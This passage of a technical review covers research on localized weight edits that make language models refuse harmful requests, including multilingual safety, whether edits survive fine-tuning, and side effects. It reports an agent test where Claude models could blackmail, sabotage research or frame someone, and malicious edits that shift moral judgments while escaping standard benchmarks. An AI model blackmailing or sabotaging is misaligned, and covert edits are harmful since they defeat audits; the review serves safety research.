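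Kasliwal and colleagues tested their circuit-restricted edits on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests. They made one edit for each category of harm, so the test also shows whether an edit for one category affects the others. The table gives the share of requests refused.

| Requests | Gemma-3-4B, unedited (%) | Gemma, matching edit (%) | Gemma, crime edit (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, unedited (%) | Llama, matching edit (%) | Llama, crime edit (%) |
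|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crime | 75.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| hate | 73.8 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 75.0 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| health advice | 0.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| legal advice | 20.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| sexual content | 70.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 82.5 |

Every edit raised refusals across the whole benchmark, by 3 to 24 percentage points, but not always in the category it targeted. The edit for sexual content slightly lowered Llama's refusals of sexual requests, and the hate edit barely changed Gemma's refusals of hateful ones.

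The crime edit did at least as well as the matching edit in every category except legal advice on Gemma. Kasliwal and colleagues take this kind of spread as evidence that the edits capture general safety representations. It also means the edits are much less selective than their names suggest. A developer who wants a model to refuse help with crimes but still discuss legal questions may not get that from the crime edit. Whether such spread is good depends on what the developer intended, as with the moral judgments that shifted after a single edit.

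The edits may also only have made the models more likely to refuse any request. Kasliwal and colleagues measured needless refusals on a different set of prompts, but not on harmless counterparts of the SORRY-Bench requests. The health results are weak evidence because they are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests there were only about ten prompts.

The experiments on C-ΔΘ, NeST, SN-Tune and EVA mostly test refusals one request at a time, and none reports a test in long conversations or agent tasks. In a long conversation, a user can spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages. An agent can cause harm through an action, such as sending an email, without writing anything that looks like a harmful answer. An edit that makes the model open its reply with a refusal may not help in either case.

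### New languages

Safety training in English often protects a model less well in other languages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because each language has its own safety neurons. The lists from their search typically overlapped by less than 30 percent, measured for two languages x and y as:

overlap = neurons in both lists / neurons in the list for y

They conclude that safety doesn't transfer between languages, but the overlap between two lists of neurons is only indirect evidence for that. Different English prompts also produce different lists, so language may not account for all of the difference. A direct test would train the English neurons and count refusals in Thai.

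Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, came closer to such a test. They used English prompts to find safety neurons, then amplified those neurons' activations while the model answered in other languages. This made unsafe answers less common in several languages, though by very different amounts.

Liang and colleagues also found less overlap for languages with little training data. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Liang's group searched only the gate and up matrices and divided the number of shared neurons by the number that appear on either language's list. If two languages have 100 neurons each and share 30, Liang's measure gives 18 percent and Zhao's gives 30 percent.

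They suggest that in low-overlap languages, amplification strengthens the wrong pattern of activations. Their weight edit therefore tries to make a harmful request in such a language produce the English pattern. It has four steps:

1. **Find the neurons.** They translate harmful and harmless prompts into each language and select neurons whose activations differ clearly between the two.
2. **Measure the gap.** X holds a layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the other language, W holds the weights of the safety neurons, and Y holds those neurons' activations for the corresponding English prompts. The gap is D = Y − XW.
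3. **Solve for the change Δ.** It should close the gap on harmful prompts and have little effect on the inputs H from harmless ones.
4. **Simplify the change.** A rank limit keeps only its most important directions, so that it doesn't fit noise in the small number of examples.

The third step minimizes:

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖HΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

Before the rank limit, the solution is:

Δ = (XᵀX + γHᵀH + λI)⁻¹ XᵀD

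This formula closely resembles MEMIT's, with the harmless inputs in place of the old keys. Suppose a neuron has a single input, which is 1 for a harmful Thai prompt and 0.5 for a harmless one, and the neuron's output is 0.6 too low on the harmful prompt. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the weight changes by 0.6 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.48. That closes 80 percent of the gap but also raises the output on the harmless prompt by 0.24. Liang and colleagues call the second term a null-space constraint, but it's only a penalty, so harmless behavior can still change. The formula also leaves out the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block.

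They tested the edit on 313 harmful requests machine-translated from English into seven languages. MPO is an existing method that trains the model to be as safe in other languages as it is in English. The table shows the attack success rate for three of the seven models and four of the languages.

| Model | Method | English (%) | Japanese (%) | Bengali (%) | Hebrew (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
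| Llama-3.2-1B | none | 1.9 | 47.6 | 57.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | weight edit | 0.0 | 25.9 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MPO | 0.0 | 24.9 | 48.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | both | 0.0 | 21.1 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 1.9 | 25.2 | 35.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weight edit | 1.3 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MPO | 1.3 | 16.0 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | both | 0.6 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
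| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 5.1 | 12.5 | 31.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | weight edit | 1.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MPO | 1.9 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | both | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The edit roughly halved unsafe answers in Japanese on the Llama models, but it left Bengali far behind English and made Hebrew slightly worse. Its average result was better than MPO's on both Llama models and worse on all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the best average on every model, so the edit seems more useful as an addition to multilingual training than as a replacement.

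Liang and colleagues call the test "zero-shot" because the test prompts are new, but the method calculates the edit from translated prompts in the same languages. The results therefore show that the edit carries over to new requests, but not that it would help in a language for which the developer has no examples.

The edit's results didn't depend much on the exact list of neurons or on the rank limit. On Llama-3.2-1B, neurons found with a linear probe gave an average attack success rate of 14.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the method's own neurons and 28.3 percent without an edit. The reference examples mattered much more. When Liang and colleagues used only one of their two sets, the attack success rate rose to 68.6 percent and accuracy in mathematics fell to almost zero.

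### Broad alignment training can also fail to generalize

The small number of edited weights may not explain all these failures. Liu and colleagues compared nine editing methods with each other, but not with full fine-tuning on the same sentences. Full fine-tuning on "Darrieux's mother language is English" would also give the model no examples of when not to say "English".

Anthropic's experience with its own models suggests that carryover depends heavily on the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a test in which Claude acts as an agent in a fictional dilemma and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools, which was enough for chat but didn't carry over to agent tasks. Refusal edits made from single chat requests could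 easily have the same gap.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 percent with more data of this kind. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

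A different dataset, in which the user, rather than Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, achieved the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did best on overall misbehavior in an audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment.

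Even so, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand. The same localized edit might likewise generalize differently in two models that looked equally safe before the edit.

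Most refusal edits train on short demonstrations of refusing, which are similar to the data that generalized worst for Kutasov and colleagues. A developer could instead train only selected neurons on the ethical-advice data, then use the agent test and the audits to compare the result with full fine-tuning on the same data. If the two did equally well, poor generalization would be mainly due to the data. If the localized version did worse, the restriction on which weights can change would be partly responsible.

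## Whether edits survive further training

After a developer releases an edited model, customers may fine-tune it for medicine, finance or another language. This fine-tuning can erase the edit even if no example contradicts it, because the new loss has no term that preserves the edit.

### Two ways to lose an edit

After a ROME edit, a matrix W′ turns the key k* into the value v*. Suppose that fine-tuning then adds D to the matrix, and that changes in earlier layers add e to the key. The matrix now retrieves:

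(W′ + D)(k* + e) = v* + Dk* + W′e + De

Dk* comes from changes to the edited weights, and W′e comes from changes to the activations that reach them. W′e can be large even if the edited matrix stays frozen. In the two-dimensional ROME example, the edit changed the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (0, 2). If the key drifts to (1.3, 0.7) while the edited matrix stays fixed, the output becomes (0.48, 1.52), almost halfway back to the old value.

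### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured this decay in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They inserted up to 10,000 facts, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated commonsense questions, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or its variant DoRA. The table shows some results on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

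| Model | Edits | Later training | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 with AlphaEdit | LoRA | 93.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 with AlphaEdit | LoRA | 93.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 with MEMIT | LoRA | 86.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 with MEMIT | full | 86.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-J | 1,000 with MEMIT | full | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,000 with MEMIT | full | 77.9 | 81.2 |

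On average, full fine-tuning removed 38.1 percent of the editing success and LoRA removed 28.7 percent. But the loss from full fine-tuning was 74.4 percent on Llama-2 and only 4.5 percent on GPT-J, where it did less damage than LoRA, so the averages are a poor guide to the loss on a particular model.

The paper reports that 25.3 percent of AlphaEdit's successful edits on GPT-J stopped working in the worst case on zsRE, but this headline figure probably understates the decay. In the same experiment, the success rate fell by almost 40 points from 89.8 percent, which would require at least 44 percent of the successful edits to fail. The two figures must rest on different definitions of success.

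When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. One edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit work. After one batch of edits, a model gave Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States", and it gave the intended answer, "English", only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the same batch had interfered with each other and that fine-tuning removed some of the interference. This could also explain the small rise on GPT-2 XL.

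AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the preserved facts barely use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes its edits fragile, because the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalize changes in those directions. This explanation is incomplete. The gradient for a matrix is the product of an error signal and the matrix's input, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the weights along directions that the inputs never use. Two common training methods, Adam and LoRA, can change the weights along those directions, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately and LoRA starts from a random matrix that mixes directions together.

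Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' activations before and after editing and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted activations much more than editing did, across all layers and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits that survived had produced larger shifts than those that fine-tuning erased. The gap between fine-tuning and editing was clearest in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2, the two models that lost the most edits. GPT-J may therefore have kept more edits because fine-tuning disturbed it less. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute its stability to its larger feed-forward matrices, but the difference in size seems too small to explain such a large difference in how many edits survived.

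In another test, the researchers made 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact to Llama-2, then trained only some of its layers. Almost all of the edits worked at first. Success fell to 66 percent when they trained only the edited layers and to 72 percent when they trained only the other layers, so edits can decay even if the weights that hold them don't change.

The paper's more surprising claim is that training only some layers erases more edits than training all of them. This is doubtful, because the all-layer results in that comparison, 98.00 and 90.55 percent, are identical to results the paper lists elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Its main all-layer results for Llama-2 with the same 100 edits are 61 and 66 percent, about the same as for training only the edited layers.

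### Edited facts compared with pretrained ones

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, so edited facts need to be compared with facts the model learned in pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and tracked 100 others from pretraining. They removed training text that shared keywords with the tested facts, then fine-tuned the model on web text, factual statements, movie reviews or instructions.

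Edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well than pretrained facts. Editing had already cut the share of pretrained facts the model got right from 100 to about 80 percent, but fine-tuning barely lowered it further. How well edits survived also depended on the editing method. MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the edit, produced edits that lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of training. ROME and MEMIT did worst in those three, but ROME did best when the later training consisted of factual statements in the same format as the edits.

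An edited fact could fade during further training even when the model initially gave it a high probability. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.26 as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to "Apple" with a probability of 0.99. After less than half a pass through the web text, the probability of "Apple" had fallen to 0.30, and after two passes the top answer was "Intel".

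Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many different phrasings and stores them across several layers. A ROME edit uses one phrasing and changes one layer. When Wen and Zhang edited an early layer and later trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. But training took more passes through the data, and the frozen layers limited what the model could learn. Freezing the edited layers also fails if earlier edits occupy most of the model's layers.

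This result is compatible with the decay that Cheng and colleagues saw when they trained only unedited layers, because those layers presumably included some before the edit, and training them can change the key. If every layer up to and including the edited one stays frozen, D and e are both zero and the matrix still retrieves v*. Training can then affect only how later layers use v*.

### Refusal edits after mathematics training

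The experiments so far have all tested edits to facts. Refusals may be even more vulnerable to further training, because ordinary fine-tuning data show the model answering request after request, which is close to training it not to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues tested this directly. They suspected that later training damages refusals because some safety neurons are also "foundation neurons", which the model uses for text in general. To find these, they ran their neuron search on Wikipedia text. Their method RSN-Tune works like SN-Tune but trains only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons. They applied each method to a chat model, fine-tuned the result on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and measured the ASR on harmful requests.

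| Model | Refusal edit | Mathematics training | ASR (%) | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | none | no | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | none | yes | 41.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SN-Tune | yes | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RSN-Tune | yes | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | no | 36.0 | 43.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | yes | 79.0 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SN-Tune | yes | 72.0 | 61.8 |
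| Mistral-7B-Instruct | RSN-Tune | yes | 41.0 | 63.2 |

The ordinary SN-Tune edit hardly survived. It had cut Mistral's ASR on plain requests from 36 percent to zero, but after mathematics training the ASR was 72 percent. RSN-Tune preserved much more safety, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. Even so, both models were less safe than before any editing or fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues say there are too few non-overlapping neurons to preserve refusals completely. Their explanation for the improvement is plausible, but some of the benefit could come from changing fewer neurons. Training an equal number of randomly chosen safety neurons would have been a useful control.

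Indirect evidence suggests that narrow edits to values and other dispositions may be less durable than broad ones. Soligo and colleagues found that narrow misalignment was less robust to disturbances of the weights than general misalignment. If the same holds for good dispositions, an edit that affects one topic might fade sooner than a broad change in character.

### Freezing the located weights

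RSN-Tune makes its change before the later training and does not alter that training. A developer who controls the later training can instead use a mask to keep important weights from changing. In Safety Preserving Adaptation, Qi and colleagues score every weight with their Expected Safety Impact measure and then fine-tune only those with little effect on safety. They report that this kept the loss of safety within 1 percent after 1,000 steps of instruction training on several tasks.

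Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim's Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis may explain why protecting a few components could be enough to preserve safety. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, current safety training teaches a model to choose, at the start of its response, whether to answer or refuse. A small set of components could suffice for that choice. Li and Kim sort components into those critical for safety, those critical for usefulness, those that serve both and those that are redundant. They found that models kept their safety when they froze certain safety-critical components during fine-tuning. They also trained refusals into redundant components, which reduced the loss of other abilities.

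If the hypothesis is right, freezing protects only a shallow decision. Li's example is a model that refuses to explain how to steal money but is more likely to comply if the user says the theft is meant to help people. Freezing would preserve that weakness too. Li proposes developing models that keep reconsidering whether to continue as they write, which would require more than protecting the existing neurons.

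Freezing also depends on identifying the right neurons, and Li, Su and colleagues showed that the set identified changes with the prompts. If a developer froze only the neurons that every search finds, the others could still change. Freezing every neuron found at least once would protect more, but many of these also matter for harmless requests, so the model might learn its new task less well.

An incomplete list of weights may still be useful, since the largely different sets in *SafeEvo* could each produce refusals. A developer might then need to freeze only one set, as long as the activations reaching it stay similar and fine-tuning doesn't change the other weights in ways that override it. The low loss with Safety Preserving Adaptation suggests that this can work for at least 1,000 steps, but it doesn't show that the frozen weights are the only ones that matter. A good test would be to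 freeze lists from different prompt sets, and random lists of equal size, and compare refusals after the same fine-tuning.

### Spreading refusals over more neurons

NeuronGuard, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, tries to make refusals depend less on any one list. It adds safety training to the developer's own fine-tuning. A linear classifier for each layer identifies the 5 percent of neurons that best predict whether a request is harmful, and the method updates this list every 200 steps. The safety loss has three parts:

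loss = refusal loss + refusal loss with the listed neurons switched off + difference between the two outputs

The middle term trains other neurons to produce refusals. Those neurons can then enter the next list, which spreads refusal to still more neurons.

The safety loss can conflict with the task the developer wants to teach. If the two gradients g₁ and g₂ point in opposing directions, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the opposing part:

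ĝ₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Suppose the task gradient is (1, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 0). Their dot product is negative (−1), which means they conflict. The correction removes the conflicting part of the task gradient and leaves (0, 1).

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on datasets of 2,000 examples. The table compares NeuronGuard with fine-tuning without a defense and with SafeNeuron, an earlier method that freezes a fixed list of safety neurons while training the others. The ASR columns show attack success rates for models fine-tuned to classify movie reviews, under the most successful of five jailbreak methods and under an attack that disables safety neurons directly.

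| Model | Defense | Accuracy, reviews (%) | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) | ASR, best jailbreak (%) | ASR, neurons disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 93 | 65 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeNeuron | 87 | 60 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NeuronGuard | 92 | 62 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 92 | 65 | 41 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeNeuron | 86 | 60 | 10 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NeuronGuard | 89 | 58 | 1 | 2 |
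| Falcon3-7B | none | 94 | 68 | 30 | 81 |
| Falcon3-7B | SafeNeuron | 88 | 63 | 6 | 28 |
| Falcon3-7B | NeuronGuard | 93 | 66 | 1 | 2 |

Performance fell only modestly, except in mathematics on Qwen, where accuracy dropped by 7 points. When Gao and colleagues fixed the list of neurons in advance, as SafeNeuron does, instead of updating it, the attack success rate on Llama with disabled neurons rose from 4 to 29 percent. A list can therefore go out of date during a single fine-tuning run, which is another problem for anyone who wants to freeze the same neurons throughout.

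These results come from models trained on refusals throughout fine-tuning. They show that a developer can teach a model a new task without losing refusals, but they don't show that the refusals would survive when a customer trains the finished model on something else.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, which also makes refusals less dependent on a few neurons. The method locates the safety neurons once, freezes them and switches them off in stages, starting with the most important. Meanwhile, the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so it has to learn to refuse through its other neurons. At the end, the original neurons are switched back on.

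Dashtbani and Dmitrienko scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much useful harmful information they contained. ABS-Align training lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 0.81 to 0.11 with its safety neurons removed, and from 0.75 to 0.05 with its refusal direction suppressed. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B improved less, from 0.74 to 0.33 with neurons removed.

The controls on Gemma-2-2B show that the choice of neurons matters. The unprotected model scored 0.71. The same training lowered this to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off. Switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the full method. ABS-Align changed most ability scores by less than 4 points in either direction, but it has to keep a second, frozen copy of the model in memory. Although the intervention during training is localized, the result isn't a localized edit, because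 ABS-Align trains nearly the whole model.

ABS-Align's threat model excludes attackers who fine-tune the model to make it harmful. This exclusion matters because spreading refusals across many neurons helps when particular neurons are damaged, but it may do little against training that weakens all of them. Suppose a model refuses when its safety neurons contribute a total of at least 4. If one neuron contributes all 10, removing it ends the refusals, but if ten neurons contribute 1 each, the model can lose five and still refuse. If fine-tuning weakens every contribution by 70 percent, the total falls to 3 in both cases and the model stops refusing.

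### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A developer can also let further training damage the refusals, then restore them afterward. This takes fairly little work with NeST because a fine-tuned model usually has the same architecture as its base model, with its neurons in the same positions. Behrouzi and colleagues therefore reused the list of safety neurons and the clusters from the base model, and trained only new updates for those clusters.

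They tested this on ten models that other developers had adapted for purposes such as medical advice, role play and programming. Further training had raised the attack success rate in nine of the ten, and the average was 53.8 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for the base models. The repair lowered the average to 0.8 percent, and no repaired model was above 1.6 percent. For example, a medical version of Llama-3.2-3B went from 64.7 to 0.4 percent, and a role-play version of Qwen2.5-14B from 74.7 to 0.2 percent.

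This is good evidence that the list of neurons remains useful after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether a NeST edit survives fine-tuning, because the base models had not received the edit when other developers adapted them. The ability tests were run on the original models, so they don't show whether the repaired medical model still gives good medical advice.

The main drawback is that someone has to repeat the repair after every round of fine-tuning. A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can do this automatically before deploying each one. Once people can download the weights, the original developer cannot make them apply the repair.

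## Side effects: lost ability, needless refusals and concentrated weak points

An edit can work on new wordings and persist through further training but still damage something the developer didn't mean to change. The number of changed weights predicts this damage poorly.

### Why a small edit can have large effects

The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its hidden units. Each unit i contributes its activation a times its output vector o, a fixed list of weights:

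FFN(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) oᵢ

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that one unit can contribute to several features, so switching it off removes all of those contributions. Changing the unit's output vector is less disruptive, but the change still affects every prompt that activates the unit. If a unit helps a model both recognize threats and follow crime novels, an edit that strengthens it for refusals may also change how the model processes fiction.

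The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 (8B) into components ordered by strength σ, each of which turns one input direction v into one output direction u:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Matrices rebuilt from only the top 5 percent of this strength recovered about 63 percent of the model's performance on general language tasks. The researchers then added random changes of equal total size along different directions. Those along the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while those along the weakest barely affected it, probably because typical inputs are large along the strong directions. If a typical input is (10, 0.1), raising a weight by 0.05 shifts the output by 0.5 when the weight multiplies the first entry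 and by 0.005 when it multiplies the second.

Later layers can also amplify a small shift, because each one takes the shifted activations as its input. If 20 later layers each enlarged a shift by 10 percent, it would end up 6.7 times as large. Changes to several layers can combine. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used MEMIT to edit five layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The full edit clearly changed how the model weighs documents against its own memory, but no layer's update had a noticeable effect on its own.

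### Ability after a refusal edit

Behrouzi and colleagues tested their models on mathematics problems (GSM8K), school science questions (ARC) and exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), before and after applying NeST. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Increase in wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.2 | 60.3 | 2 |
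| ARC | 74.0 | 69.1 | 19 |
| MMLU | 60.9 | 57.2 | 9 |

They call these changes minor. That is fair for GSM8K, but a fifth more wrong answers on ARC is a noticeable loss for a method whose main appeal is that it leaves most of the model unchanged. These figures are averages, and the effect varied between models. Gemma-2b-it lost more than most, while Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 stayed level or improved slightly.

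The paper reports no results for full fine-tuning or LoRA on these three tests, so it doesn't show that NeST does less damage than either. The closest available evidence, from *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), uses different training data and tests. Full fine-tuning on refusals alone made models much safer but severely reduced their general performance. Even with general examples mixed in, Qwen2.5-7B got substantially worse at reasoning and open-ended writing. LoRA trained only on refusals reduced jailbreak success to nearly zero with little loss of ability. If that holds more widely, LoRA is a stronger alternative to NeST than full fine-tuning is.

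It isn't clear why scores on ARC and MMLU fell more than those on GSM8K. Some of the lost points could be refusals, since all three tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. Behrouzi and colleagues rely on the same scoring rule when they take the mostly preserved scores as a sign that NeST doesn't cause needless refusals. The edit may also have changed how the models handle multiple-choice questions, which ARC and MMLU use, unlike GSM8K. Counting the refusals among the new errors would help separate these explanations.

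### Needless refusals

Ten models edited with NeST refused an average of 0.9 percent of 500 harmless prompts, with individual rates from 0.2 to 1.6 percent. Behrouzi and colleagues don't give the rates for the unedited models.

The test is easy because its prompts come from the same source as the harmless training examples. A model that learned to refuse any request containing a violent word would still handle nearly all of both sets correctly, because reasoning questions rarely contain such words. But it would also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

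XSTest's borderline prompts would expose this shortcut, because a model must use the meaning of the whole request to answer them correctly. Behrouzi and colleagues report no XSTest results, so NeST's over-refusal rate on such requests is unknown.

### Damage from repeated edits

A developer who patches each new jailbreak separately will make many edits to the same model. Research on editing facts suggests that this is risky. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two early Llama models, then tested them on eight tasks, including reasoning, summarization and dialogue. As ROME edits accumulated, performance fluctuated and trended downward. A single edit with KN, an older method that changes selected neurons, altered less than 1 percent of LLaMA-1 (7B)'s parameters but reduced its performance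 to nearly zero on every task.

Gu and colleagues attributed the lost ability to excessive weight changes, which make the model overfit the edited facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. If an edit adds 0.01 to weights of 0.5 and 0.02, they grow by 2 and 50 percent, so RECT would prioritize keeping the second change. RECT preserved over 94 percent of editing performance.

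Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked the sum of the absolute weights in the edited matrices of GPT-2 XL. Over a series of edits, the sum grew by 317 percent with ROME and 61 percent with MEMIT, compared with at most 0.27 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that something goes wrong with repeated ROME edits, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning changes little, because weights can change while their sum stays the same, as when 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.4 and 0.3. In the GPT-J experiment by Yao and colleagues, fine-tuning a single part of the model changed almost every unrelated answer.

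Zhang and colleagues found that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J raised the norm of one edited matrix from about 106 to 20,947. In Llama 3, they found that the strongest directions rotated over 2,000 edits until they were almost at right angles to the original ones. Performance was stable for roughly the first 1,000 edits and then deteriorated quickly, so the early results gave little warning of the decline.

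### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues make each edit smaller by keeping only the entries of the new value v* that matter most for the new fact and setting the others to zero. Their method preserved over 70 percent of general abilities in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, but performance still declined after many edits.

REVIVE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead controls the direction of the change. It writes each update in terms of the original matrix's input and output directions and deletes every part that involves one of the k strongest:

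safe update = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, for i > k and j > k

For the matrix diag(5, 1), setting k = 1 protects the first input and output directions, so an update of [[0.2, 0.3], [0.1, 0.4]] becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.4]].

AlphaEdit's protection is approximate because it relies on a text sample, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting leakage accumulates over successive edits. REVIVE needs no text sample because it takes the directions from the weights. In its tests on Llama 3, general abilities collapsed after 3,000 edits with MEMIT or RECT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Adding REVIVE to the methods preserved an average of 86 percent of the original performance after 10,000 edits.

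KLOD, by Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, trains one down matrix but changes the loss:

loss = shortfall of the new answer + 0.6 × change among other answers + 1.2 × change on the prompt

The first term disappears once the new answer reaches a probability of 85 percent, so training stops raising it. The second keeps the relative probabilities of all other tokens close to their original values, and the third keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the original ones. The table shows results for Llama 3 after 3,000 CounterFact edits. LocFT-BF trains the same matrix with the usual loss. Ability is the average score on five general tests.

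| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Rephrasings (%) | Unrelated prompts unchanged (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

KLOD and LocFT-BF change the same matrix, so the large gap between them on unrelated prompts must come from how they change it. KLOD's smaller effect on those prompts comes with weaker generalization on this model, and it still changes more than half of the unrelated predictions. It also trains on all 3,000 facts together, in shuffled batches. To do the same, a developer whose corrections arrive one at a time would have to go back to the original weights and retrain on the full list each time.

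Another option is to store new facts outside the ordinary weight matrices. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in a memory table for short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model keeps over 96 percent of its average score on six general tasks. But the method requires a model with such a table.

The number of edits that is safe depends on the model. AlphaEdit still worked after thousands of edits in some tests on Llama 3, but in Anand's experiments 1,000 edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score to chance. Anand used a smaller text sample than the published settings call for, which may have made the damage worse. All of these remedies were developed for editing facts, so their benefits for refusals and values are unproven.

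### What standard benchmarks miss

Developers usually run an edited model on a few tests of knowledge and reasoning. Huang and colleagues did this for Behavior Editing on Llama-3-8B, averaging over five edits per method. Malicious ROME edits changed accuracy only slightly, from 62.2 to 61.8 percent on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), from 33.0 to 33.5 percent on general knowledge, and from 85.2 to 84.6 percent on judging whether one sentence follows from another. FT-M results were similar. Accuracy on GSM8K, a math test, stayed at 99.6 percent, but that score looks too high for an 8-billion-parameter model told to answer in numerals only, so the test might not detect any damage.

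Huang and colleagues consider the stable scores an advantage, because the edits have few side effects, but also a danger, because the edits are hard to detect. The danger matters more for an audit, because the same kinds of edits shifted moral accuracy across many scenarios and none of these four tests would have revealed the shift.

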